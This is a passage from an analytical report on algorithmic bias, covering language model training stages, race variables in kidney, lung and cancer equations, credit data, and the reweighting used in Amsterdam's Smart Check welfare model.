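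This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings on violent crime, since the surveys showed that Black men were more likely than White men to be arrested for their drug and driving offences. However, the gap also grew for the tool that predicts only violent arrests, from 0.9 to 4.7 points. The result depends on strong assumptions, because Zilka and colleagues applied national arrest rates to one county and had no data on which individuals had committed the missing offences. Changing their assumptions made little difference to the comparison of Black and White people but a large difference to the results for Hispanic people, which are therefore much weaker.

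Outside evidence can therefore make one explanation more likely for a particular crime and place, but that explanation may not hold for others. The evidence is also flawed, because people forget or conceal things and household surveys miss people in prison. Some newer methods look for suspicious records without a survey. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's crime records with those of similar areas. According to the paper, an unusual pattern is neither an estimate of missing crime nor proof of what caused the difference. For example, an area may have few reported burglaries because residents distrust the police or because few burglaries happen there.

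### Hidden parts and language models

Many people who want to explain a disparity can't run the experiments because the vendor keeps the training data or the model secret. Zilka and colleagues could test only tools whose scoring rules are public, which excluded COMPAS and most other commercial products. Similarly, nobody outside the company behind the British police's face-search software could retrain its network on different photographs.

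The source of bias is even harder to isolate in language models, which some employers now use to screen job applicants. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text (pretraining). The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers and on judgements of the model's own answers (post-training, which includes fine-tuning). An employer then writes a prompt, such as "Pick the ten best résumés." According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), each stage of training could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias, and researchers have not yet connected the data to the model's final behaviour across the whole process.

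Changing the prompt can change a model's results even if the model isn't retrained. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more diverse, but the underlying model was the same. Someone who saw only the pictures might have concluded that OpenAI had improved the training data.

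*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) shows what an outsider can and cannot learn about a hiring model. The researchers gave 14 language models matched job applications that differed in the race suggested by the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured applicants with White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. Later models favoured applicants with names associated with minorities, and this gap then shrank towards zero.

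The researchers suggest that post-training first reversed a preference learned from the pretraining data and later reduced the reversal. This is plausible, but newer models also differ in their pretraining data, size and design. An audit of finished models can't hold these constant, so it can't show which factor changed the direction of the gap.

### What open models reveal

A few developers publish their training data, so researchers can compare it with what the model writes. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Far Can Bias Go?* for OLMo 7B, an open language model, and Dolma, the text it learned from. They searched Dolma for 220 occupations and counted the male and female words that appeared with them. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Three versions of the model then wrote over 3 million texts about people in these jobs. The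 version with pretraining alone mentioned women even less than Dolma did. Post-training increased the share of women but left many stereotypes in place.

The comparison did not fully separate the effects of the training stages, even though all the data was open. The pretrained version can't reliably answer questions, so the researchers gave it unfinished sentences to complete, but asked the other two versions questions. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may therefore come from the change of prompt.

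Changing only the pretraining data is a stronger test. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models of the same design, each pretrained on a different selection of text. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a similar one that contradicted the stereotype. A score of 50% means no overall preference.

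One experiment used a filter that keeps the 10% of documents it rates highest for quality. The filter raised the stereotype score by 3.70 percentage points on one collection of web text but lowered it by 1.85 points on another. Whether this filter increases stereotyping therefore depends on the text it is applied to. It also depends on the test, since the score rose for both collections on a second set of sentences.

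Mixing two collections also gave results that would not be expected from either one alone. On the second set of sentences, a model scored 61.0% when trained on only the first collection, 61.9% when trained on only the second, and 63.5% when trained on a mixture with three-quarters of its text from the second collection. If each collection had affected the score in proportion to its share of the text, the mixture would have scored about 61.7%.

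Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten smaller models that had the same design and data but started from different random numbers. Their overall scores on the first test differed by up to 3.9 points, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4. A fall of 1.85 points between two single models could therefore easily be chance, and a rise of 3.70 is only somewhat more convincing. Neither the data nor the design can explain the large differences in the appearance scores, because all ten models shared both.

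Most of the preference for stereotypes appeared early. In one model, it rose most steeply during the first 7% of pretraining, and post-training changed the overall score little. Post-training did shift some stereotypes, but not always in the same direction. For stereotypes about professions, the preference grew by 14% in one family of models and 10% in another, and shrank by 9% in a third. This is another interaction, since the effect of post-training depended on the model it was applied to.

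Post-training can barely change stereotypes and still reverse the racial gap in hiring, because preferring one sentence to another differs from making a decision about an applicant. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that training with differential privacy reduced stereotyping when models scored sentences, but the improvement did not consistently carry over to writing text, answering questions or classifying people from tables of data. Yahia and colleagues' results are good evidence about where stereotypes come from in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but weak evidence about why a commercial model rejects somebody's résumé.

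*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) reports that, among models that link images and text, those trained on datasets filtered to improve performance tended to have stronger social stereotypes. The researchers compared many models, which helps to show that the pattern is common but doesn't establish what filtering did to any one of them.

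#### When the question itself is unclear

Biderman and colleagues point out that even the question "which documents caused this behaviour?" has more than one meaning. Text seen late in training tends to influence a model more. A document near the end may therefore have had a large effect on the model a company sells, but a small average effect across many models trained on the same documents in shuffled order. An applicant harmed by the model may care about the document's effect on that model, while a developer planning the next one may care more about the average.

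Developers also increasingly train models on text written by other models. Suppose an older model writes 10,000 sample job references that describe women as "helpful" and men as "brilliant". A new model trained on them learns the same pattern. Because the older model produced that training data, blaming the data doesn't explain where the older model's bias came from. Biderman and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether such text makes bias harder to detect or adds to it with each round of training.

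### Do algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

Despite these difficulties, some scholars expect algorithms to help expose discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A recruiter may not know why one applicant seemed better than another, or may hide the reason. With an algorithm, investigators can examine what it was trained to predict, which data it used and how it treats different people. They can also submit the same résumé 1,000 times under different names, whereas a recruiter would notice the repetition.

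In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst argue that discrimination by an algorithm is usually an unintended result of its use, not a programmer's choice. This can make it "unusually hard to identify the source of the problem" or explain it to a court. The code may contain no biased instruction, and there may be no prejudiced person to question.

The two sides differ partly in what they assume about access. Kleinberg and colleagues say the benefits arise only "with appropriate requirements in place", and their argument assumes investigators can see the data and test the model. If a vendor can refuse access, an algorithm may be harder to investigate than a recruiter, who can at least be questioned under oath. Barocas and Selbst's argument applies even without secrecy, because a company with all its own records may still not know which of them, or which combination of choices,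 produced a disparity.

Kleinberg and colleagues are also partly answering a different question from Barocas and Selbst. The audit of 14 hiring models supports Kleinberg and colleagues on detection, because it measured small racial gaps by submitting applications, without access to the training data. But it couldn't establish why the gaps changed, which supports Barocas and Selbst on the source. In the arrest example, even complete access to the data and code would not reveal how many people had offended.

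A company would get the benefits Kleinberg and colleagues describe only if it kept its training data and old versions of the model and prompts, and let investigators rerun them. But an employer that screens applicants with another company's language model may have only the prompt.

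## What is gained and lost when a variable is removed or added?

An institution that can't establish what caused a disparity can still change which variables its model uses. Deleting race or sex takes minutes and needs no new records. It also looks fair, because the model can no longer give different scores to two people whose files differ only in that variable. But deletion often changes less than people expect, and it can hurt the group it is meant to protect.

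### Where the effect of a deleted variable goes

Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers in each of two groups, A and B, and 10% of each group default. The bank's records wrongly list some of group B's repaid loans as defaults, so group B's recorded default rate is 20%. The bank also records whether each borrower lives in the north or south of the city, but location has no effect on repayment. 80% of group B live in the north, compared with 20% of group A.

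A model trained on both variables predicts 10% for everyone in group A and 20% for everyone in group B, and gives the district no weight. If the bank deletes group membership and retrains the model, the district becomes useful. Of the 1,000 borrowers in the north, 800 belong to group B, so the recorded default rate there is 18%, compared with 12% in the south. The district now adds 6 points to a score. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias. For a model that adds up points,

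new weight = old weight + weight of the deleted variable × difference in group B's share.

The last term compares people who have the remaining variable with those who don't. Here, group B makes up 80% of the north and 20% of the south, so the district's new weight is 0 + 10 × 0.6, or 6 points.

Deletion still narrows the gap between the groups' average scores from 10 points to 3.6. But part of the false penalty now falls on the 200 people in group A who live in the north. The penalty also comes back as the bank adds proxy variables. If the variables are unrelated to each other within each group, the gap is 5.3 points with two that each separate the groups as well as the district does, and 8.1 with five. Medical records contain many proxies. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) gives insurance status and patterns of illness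 as examples.

The bank could delete the proxy variables too, but many also carry useful information. Suppose the bank knows who missed a bill last year, and that missing one raises the true risk of default from 10% to 30%. Half of group B missed a bill, compared with a quarter of group A, and where people live is unrelated to missed bills within each group. The faulty records still add 10 percentage points to the recorded risk of everyone in group B. The model scores each applicant by the recorded default rate for their combination of variables, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 16%.

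| What the bank does | Gap in average scores | Refused in group A | Refused in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every variable | 15 points | 25% | 100% |
| Deletes group membership | 8.9 points | 40% | 90% |
| Deletes group membership and district | 5.7 points | 25% | 50% |
| Deletes missed bills as well | 0 points | 100% | 100% |
| Uses group membership in training only | 5 points | 25% | 50% |
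| Knows everyone's true risk | 5 points | 25% | 50% |

In the fifth row, the bank trains the model with group membership, then scores everybody as if they were halfway between the two groups. The group variable absorbs the false penalty during training, so missed bills keep their true weight of 20 points and the district keeps its weight of zero. Deleting group membership and district does almost as well, but the bank would have to know that the district had no predictive value and that missed bills did. Deleting all three variables closes the gap by making the scores useless.

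If the extra 10 points are a real difference in risk, keeping every variable is instead the most accurate choice, and the training-only method underestimates group B's risk by 5 points and overestimates group A's by the same amount. The records are identical in both cases, so the bank can't tell from them which method to use.

Leaving out race does not guarantee equal treatment. The New York bail algorithm favoured white defendants over equally risky Black defendants even though it had no information about race or ethnicity. In credit, Blattner and Nelson's separate model for minority applicants ranked them no better than the shared model did. A lender that ignores race may therefore lose very little ability to rank applicants within a group, although a ranking can't show whether a whole group's scores are too high or too low.

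### Race and kidney function

A large real-world example of removing a variable comes from American medicine. Doctors judge kidney function by the filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys clean per minute, adjusted for body size. The rate is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from a patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A rate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease. Once the rate falls to 20, a patient can start to collect waiting time for a transplant.

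Until recently, the standard equations also used race. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough* (2024) that the two most common ones raised Black patients' estimates by 21% and 16%. If the other variables put a Black patient's rate at 18, the equation with the 16% increase reported about 21, so the patient had to wait until the disease got worse.

The usual justification for the race coefficient was that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this a misconception without evidence. Black participants in the underlying studies did have more creatinine on average at the same measured filtration rate, and the coefficient described that pattern. But race is a crude stand-in for whatever caused the difference, and the equation applied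 the same increase to a Black bodybuilder and a frail Black 80-year-old.

In 2021, the researchers who developed the second equation refitted it to the same data without race. They then compared estimates from several equations with direct measurements from 4,050 people. The table shows the typical error in the estimates, with a plus sign where they were too high.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
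|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| The same, with the race coefficient dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, without race (2021) | −0.1 | +2.9 |

Some hospitals had dropped the race coefficient without refitting the equation, which put the whole error on Black patients. Refitting the equation without it divided the error between the groups, because creatinine and the other variables made up for part of the coefficient's effect. The gap between the groups' errors was 7.6 points with either method, more than twice the gap under the old equation. The developers also varied the share of Black participants in the training data from 0% to 100%, which shifted the error from one group to the other but didn't shrink the gap.

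Adding cystatin C, another substance that kidneys filter from the blood, worked better. With creatinine and cystatin C in the equation but not race, the gap was 3.0, slightly smaller than under the old equation with race. Estimates for individuals also became more accurate. In the meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, equations based on creatinine alone came within 30% of the true rate for 82.6% of Black participants and 87.2% of others. With cystatin C, the figure for Black participants was 88.1%, though a difference between the groups remained.

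So the case for the 2021 creatinine equation has to rest on the effects of its errors, because the errors are not equal across groups. A low estimate of kidney function can bring earlier diagnosis and treatment, and Black Americans are at least three times as likely as white Americans to progress to kidney failure. By the developers' estimate, switching to the new equation would raise the number of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 4.6 to 5.2 million and lower the number among everyone else from 25.2 to 22.0 million. Some people in the second group would lose a correct diagnosis. An estimate that is too low can also harm Black patients, by giving them an unnecessary diagnosis or denying them a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys.

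#### What changed for patients

The clearest benefit so far is in transplants. American transplant centres have had to use the race-free equation since July 2022, and in 2023 they had to restore waiting time that Black candidates had lost. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 Black candidates regained an average of 2.7 years, and one regained 21. Another 104 regained nothing because the centre could not find the necessary laboratory results, though some of them may have qualified. Restoring waiting time also moves other candidates down the list, which matters because kidneys are scarce.

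At Stanford Health Care, the new equation had no visible effect on referrals to kidney specialists. Cusick and colleagues examined the records of 547,194 patients from 2019 to 2023. The switch in December 2021 lowered Black patients' estimates by 10% on average and moved 18% of their measurements to a more severe stage. The researchers projected earlier trends in referrals and visits past the switch and compared them with the actual numbers.

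| Black patients, per 10,000 each quarter | With the new equation | Expected with the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to a specialist | 34 | 38 (28 to 53) |
| Visits to a specialist | 188 | 189 (165 to 218) |

The ranges in brackets are wide because only about 5% of the patients were Black. For referrals, the results fit anything from a fall of 43% to a rise of 23%, so the study can't rule out a useful improvement. A real effect might be small because most changes of stage were between the two mildest stages, and doctors consider other signs of disease before referring anyone. The typical wait for a specialist also grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023.

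These results don't contradict Northwestern's. A transplant centre must use a fixed rule to convert the estimate into waiting time, whereas a doctor at Stanford could see a lower estimate and still make the same decision.

#### Adoption by 2026

AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* reports that 30.3% of laboratories in a March 2022 survey had adopted the new equations. Adoption in the United States has since become widespread, but not complete. In April 2026, the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan (NKFM, 2026) was offering laboratories a template letter to announce the switch. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that some portable analysers still can't easily run the new equation, and that pharmacy leaders at one health system resisted it because they were concerned about drug doses. Cost also limits the use of cystatin C, for example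 at Cook County Health in Chicago, where 20% to 30% of patients pay for their own care.

Drug dosing is changing more slowly. Many pharmacists still use a formula that is almost 50 years old and came from a study of 249 white men. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for replacing it with the 2021 equation. Outside kidney care, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialities and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools.

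European kidney and laboratory associations have advised against the 2021 equation. Many European countries never applied the race coefficient, so for them the new equation mostly raises estimates that needed no correction. It overestimates the filtration rate of white Europeans by about 6 points, according to *Prevalence of Hyperkalemia in a Contemporary European Cohort*. In the cohort studied in *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of patients no longer met the criteria for kidney disease after the switch. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, a study of 21,617 people in Amsterdam, found that estimates fell for Ghanaian and African Surinamese participants, but few people's diagnoses changed.

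Comparing kidney function equations by AUC would miss most of this dispute. *Kidney function and kidney failure prediction in a large multiethnic population* (Diao, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) compared four equations in 1.9 million Israeli patients. The equations' AUCs for predicting kidney failure within five years differed by at most 0.016, yet the share of adults with chronic kidney disease ranged from 8.5% to 10.8%, depending on the equation. The equations ranked patients in nearly the same order but placed different numbers of them below the threshold.

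### When leaving out race hides a risk

Removing race from an algorithm can also work against Black patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, used data on 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Family history is a known risk factor, but the records of it were uneven. Black participants had slightly higher cancer rates, yet only 5.9% reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants. They were also more likely to answer "don't know", which the main analysis treated as "no".

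The researchers built one model without race and another that included race and let family history count differently for each group. In the race-blind model, people with a recorded family history had 1.26 times the odds of cancer of those without one. This was an average of two very different figures in the second model, 1.80 for white participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The race-blind model therefore gave family history too little weight for white participants and too much for Black participants. It also underestimated Black participants' risk overall and overestimated white participants' risk.

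With race included, the Black share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If doctors used the model to decide whom to screen, more Black people would get screening.

Zink and colleagues attribute the difference in family history largely to under-reporting, but that alone would have a small effect. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants also had a family history, which multiplied their odds by 1.80, but only 5.9% reported it. The 2.5% who didn't report it would be a small part of the group without a recorded history, so the measured ratio would fall only to about 1.76. False reports could lower it further, and so could chance, since the margin of error for Black participants runs from 0.75 to 1.34.

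The model's other change probably had a larger effect on who was flagged. Among people with no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants. About 94% of Black participants are in that group, so raising their scores affects many more people than reweighting family history does. Zink and colleagues say this excess risk probably reflects screening, access to care and environment as well as gaps in the records, which would make race a proxy for several things missing from the data.

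The ranking improved very little, with overall AUC rising from 0.606 to 0.613, and neither model was good at telling who would get cancer. The researchers warn that adding race may not help when the label is biased. In the earlier example of two equally sick groups, group membership only helped the model reproduce the doctors' missed diagnoses. Cancer is a much better label than recorded illness or cost, and the results held when the researchers defined cancer in other ways.

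#### A similar test with mixed results

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients in California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. They predicted whose cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could monitor those patients more closely. For Black patients, a model without race overestimated the risk of those least likely to relapse and underestimated the risk of those most likely to. Adding race largely corrected this, but other measures got worse.

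The table shows each measure before and after the researchers added race, when everyone with a risk above 5% is flagged. Net benefit is the value of the recurrences caught minus the burden of needless monitoring, as a percentage of the best possible result. At this threshold, missing one recurrence counts as much as monitoring 19 people unnecessarily.

| Patients | False negative rate | False positive rate | Net benefit |
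|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

With race added, the model caught more recurrences in every minority group but also led to more needless monitoring. It missed more recurrences among White patients. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false negative rates narrowed slightly, from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, while the gap in false positive rates more than tripled, from 5.6 to 17.8. For Black patients, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra recurrences caught, so net benefit fell. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone would have scored 67.5%, higher than either model.

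Khor and colleagues also tried letting the effect of every variable differ by race, and fitting a separate model for each group. Both approaches lowered AUC, most of all for minority groups. Only 490 patients were Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and about 60 of them relapsed, which is too few to learn a reliable rule from. The small numbers also make the table uncertain. For example, the 10.0% false negative rate for these patients could plausibly be anything from 2% to 19%.

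### Rent and bank data in credit scores

Lenders rarely consider adding race, but many are interested in other new variables. A better model did little to close the gap in precision for American mortgage applicants, because much of the error was noise that only new information could reduce. Rent payments are an obvious variable to add. Most American landlords don't report them to credit bureaus, so a tenant can pay on time for ten years and still have a thin credit file. A lender could also look at an applicant's bank account to see how steady their income is and how often the money runs out.

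Suppose 100 people have thin credit files that look the same to a bank. The risk of default is 5% for 70 of them and 30% for the other 30, so the average is 12.5%. With rent records, the bank could tell exactly which group each person belongs to.

| | Bank refuses risks above 10% | Bank refuses risks above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without rent records | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Approved with rent records | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

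The same records help 70 people at the stricter bank but lead the other bank to refuse 30 people it would otherwise have approved. Refusing those 30 may spare some of them a debt they can't repay, but it doesn't widen access to credit. In Blattner and Nelson's simulation, more precise scores similarly caused some low-income applicants to lose their loans.

Real rent records contain mistakes. If a tenth of the 70 reliable tenants wrongly appear to have paid late, the bank sees 37 late payers with an average risk of 25% and refuses them all. At the more lenient bank, seven good borrowers lose a loan because of the new variable. If such mistakes affect 5% of reliable tenants in group A and 20% in group B, reliable tenants in group B are four times as likely to be refused a loan because of them. People who live with relatives or pay rent in cash may have no record.

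Bank data can also bring back the attribute the lender deleted. An account may show donations to a mosque, transfers to family abroad or disability benefits. A lender can leave out these payments and use only totals, such as monthly income and the lowest balance, but totals can be proxies too. Proxies may do little harm if the labels are sound, but if the labels contain a false penalty against one group, every new proxy helps the model reproduce it. For example, going from one proxy to five raised the gap from 3.6 points to 8.1.

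Asking for bank data can also hurt applicants who value their privacy, even if sharing is voluntary, because declining to share soon becomes a sign of risk. Suppose all 70 low-risk applicants could prove their reliability by sharing their data, but five prefer to keep their spending private. The bank can't distinguish these five from the 30 high-risk applicants, who also have reason not to share. It therefore assigns all 35 the average risk of about 26% and refuses them. Before the lenient bank began asking for the data, it would have lent to all five.

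New data may also do little to help anyone, as with the payday loan data that Blattner and Nelson tried. A lender should therefore test a new variable on past applicants before asking everyone for bank statements.

### When removal or addition helps

The label is the first thing to check. If it understates one group's need or overstates its risk, adding the protected attribute helps the model reproduce that error. Removing the attribute limits the effect, but proxies for it remain, so correcting the label is better. If the label is sound but another variable is less reliable for one group, as family history was, adding the attribute can improve predictions for that group. This requires enough people in the group to estimate the difference, and Khor and colleagues' smallest groups had too few.

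A direct measurement is usually better than either choice. Measuring cystatin C made the race coefficient largely unnecessary, and a complete family history might replace part of the race adjustment in cancer screening. But a new measurement costs money, and if only richer patients get it, the accuracy gap between rich and poor may grow.

Even an accurate estimate of the errors doesn't settle the matter, because the same error can help a person in one decision and hurt in another. Lung function is a good example. Equations with a race variable expected lower lung capacity from Black patients, so a low reading was more likely to pass as normal. In 2023, European and American lung societies endorsed equations without race, which rate the same reading as a sign of worse lungs in a Black patient. Horsfall and colleagues collected estimates of the consequences:

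- The number of Black adults eligible for disability compensation would double, while the number of white adults would fall by 25%.
- Black and Asian candidates for a lung transplant would wait 4.3 days less, and Hispanic and white candidates 1.1 days more.
- More Black applicants would fail the lung tests for jobs such as firefighting.
- Surgeons who considered hypothetical cases referred 79% of Black patients for lung cancer surgery with the old equations and 53% with the new ones.

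Most of these figures come from models or imagined cases, so the real effects may differ. A lower score helps when it qualifies someone for money or treatment and hurts when it rules them out of a job or an operation. A hospital could use different equations for different decisions, but doctors would then have two lung function scores for the same patient. If it uses one equation, it should run the old and new versions on the same patients and count how many cross the threshold for each decision. It should then follow those patients, since Stanford's experience suggests that a new number on a laboratory report may not change what doctors do.

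## Does rebalancing the data or collecting more of it repair the system?

A team can also keep the same variables and change the cases the model learns from. It can reweight the existing cases so that some count more than others, collect new ones, or generate artificial ones. Reweighting is the easiest of these because it needs only the existing records and each person's group.

### How reweighting works

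Suppose a city has records of 1,000 welfare investigations, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. Investigators found errors in 40% of group A's applications and 60% of group B's, or 48% overall. To rebalance the data, an analyst calculates how many cases with and without errors each group would have if both had the overall rate, then divides each of those numbers by the actual number.

| | Cases on record | Cases if both groups had 48% | Weight |
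|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, error | 240 | 288 | 1.2 |
| Group A, no error | 360 | 312 | 0.87 |
| Group B, error | 240 | 192 | 0.8 |
| Group B, no error | 160 | 208 | 1.3 |

In general,

weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both.

During training, each case counts in proportion to its weight, so the model learns as if both groups had the same error rate. A variable that predicted errors only as a proxy for the group then no longer predicts them. In the example of the bank whose records exaggerated group B's defaults, deleting group membership still left a gap of 3.6 points because the model used district as a proxy. Reweighting would close that gap and give everybody a score of 15%.

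Everyone's true risk in that example was 10%, so the new scores are equal but too high. If the recorded difference had been real, equal scores would be wrong for both groups. Reweighting assumes, without testing it, that the two groups should have the same rate. It also gives every error recorded in group B a weight of 0.8, whether or not the investigator was right.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured the harm from reweighting when the labels are correct and the difference between groups is real. In their simulations, one group made up 20% of the population and had a case rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Reweighting hardly changed overall accuracy, but it raised the smaller group's false negative rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in false negative rates between the groups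 narrowed, but roughly three-quarters of that change came from missing more cases in the smaller group.

Ionescu and colleagues use postpartum depression to show that the effect of reweighting depends on the accuracy of the labels. If the illness is more common in a minority group and doctors record it accurately, reweighting makes the model miss more of the group's cases. If doctors overlook it in that group, the recorded rate is too low, and reweighting may partly correct the error.

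In a fraud check, by contrast, a group can benefit when its scores fall, because a missed case means nobody investigates the applicant. Amsterdam used reweighting for this purpose.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over that first decision. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), it forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

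The model used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the city tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postal codes. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes two problems with these records. More than half the cases had the label "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, and the city admitted that its staff had to interpret what the label meant.

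The table shows the first model's results by nationality. The last two rows follow from the published figures.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share labelled worth investigating | 47% | 60% |
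| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. But among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were 70% more likely to be flagged. These measures conflict partly because the two groups' recorded base rates differ, as in the COMPAS dispute.

The city chose to equalise the third row to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. On this measure, non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality did almost twice as badly as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

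The team then reweighted the training data by Western and non-Western nationality. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants with errors and more to those without, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In testing, this nearly eliminated the gap the city had chosen to close. The model also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Even in testing, the repair made some disparities worse. The share of flags that were wrong became more unequal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the difference in false positive rates between parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that weights based on nationality would not guarantee fair treatment for groups such as migrant women. The city could have calculated weights for combinations of traits, but it would soon have run short of data. Nationality, sex and parenthood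 alone produce 8 groups and 16 weights, which leaves an average of about 210 training cases per weight and far fewer for the rarest combinations.

In 2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July. The disparities reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted flagging. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

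### Why did the disparities reverse?

The threshold is the best explanation for the extra investigations. Suppose half the training cases were worth investigating, but only 7% of all applicants are. After correcting for this difference in base rates, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a true risk of only about 9%. To flag only people with a true risk of at least 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These figures are rough because 7% is the share of applicants that caseworkers flagged, not the share with errors. But Lighthouse Reports also concluded from the pilot's many false positives that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

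A low threshold is a weaker explanation for why the disparities changed direction. It could have contributed, since lowering a threshold can add more people from one group than from another, as it did in the British face searches. Testing this would require the pilot's results at several thresholds. The city shared counts for each group, dataset and model version, but not for different thresholds.

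The applicants may also have changed. The city's chosen measure is sensitive to this, because

share of a group wrongly flagged = false positive rate × share of the group not worth investigating.

Asiaee and Aryan showed that false positive rates stay the same when only base rates change. The share of people wrongly flagged does change, however, so the balance that the city achieved in testing might not have lasted even if nothing but base rates had changed.

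However, lower base rates alone would probably have hurt non-Dutch applicants, not Dutch ones. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of each group in testing, and the base rates were the 47% and 60% in the table. Its false positive rates would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for the others. At those rates, if the base rate fell to 7% in both groups, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch ones. If the base rate for Dutch applicants was 7%, the model would wrongly flag a larger share of them only if the base rate for non-Dutch applicants was above 29%. So if a change in the population caused the reversal, probably more than the base rates changed. Perhaps some variables no longer meant the same thing, in which case weights calculated from old cases could have overcorrected.

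Subjective labels could have distorted both the training and the test. A flag counted as wrong if the staff who reviewed the application disagreed with it. If staff cleared Dutch citizens and women more readily than others, the model would seem to wrongly flag these groups more often, even if all groups made mistakes at the same rate. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these two groups more often, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The published data don't include a proper test, in which two investigators would independently judge the same files without knowing the applicants' sex or nationality.

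Finally, the reversal could be partly chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 9% of the men and 11% of the women, a ratio of 1.22. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would still appear about 18% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged 18% of the men and 22% of the women, the ratio would be the same, but the chance would fall to about 5%. Lighthouse Reports published the counts, so anyone can run this calculation on the real figures and check whether each group's error rates changed between the test and the pilot. If they did, a change in base rates can't be the whole explanation. The counts aren't enough to check whether the labels were right.

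#### The city's account and the limits of the audit

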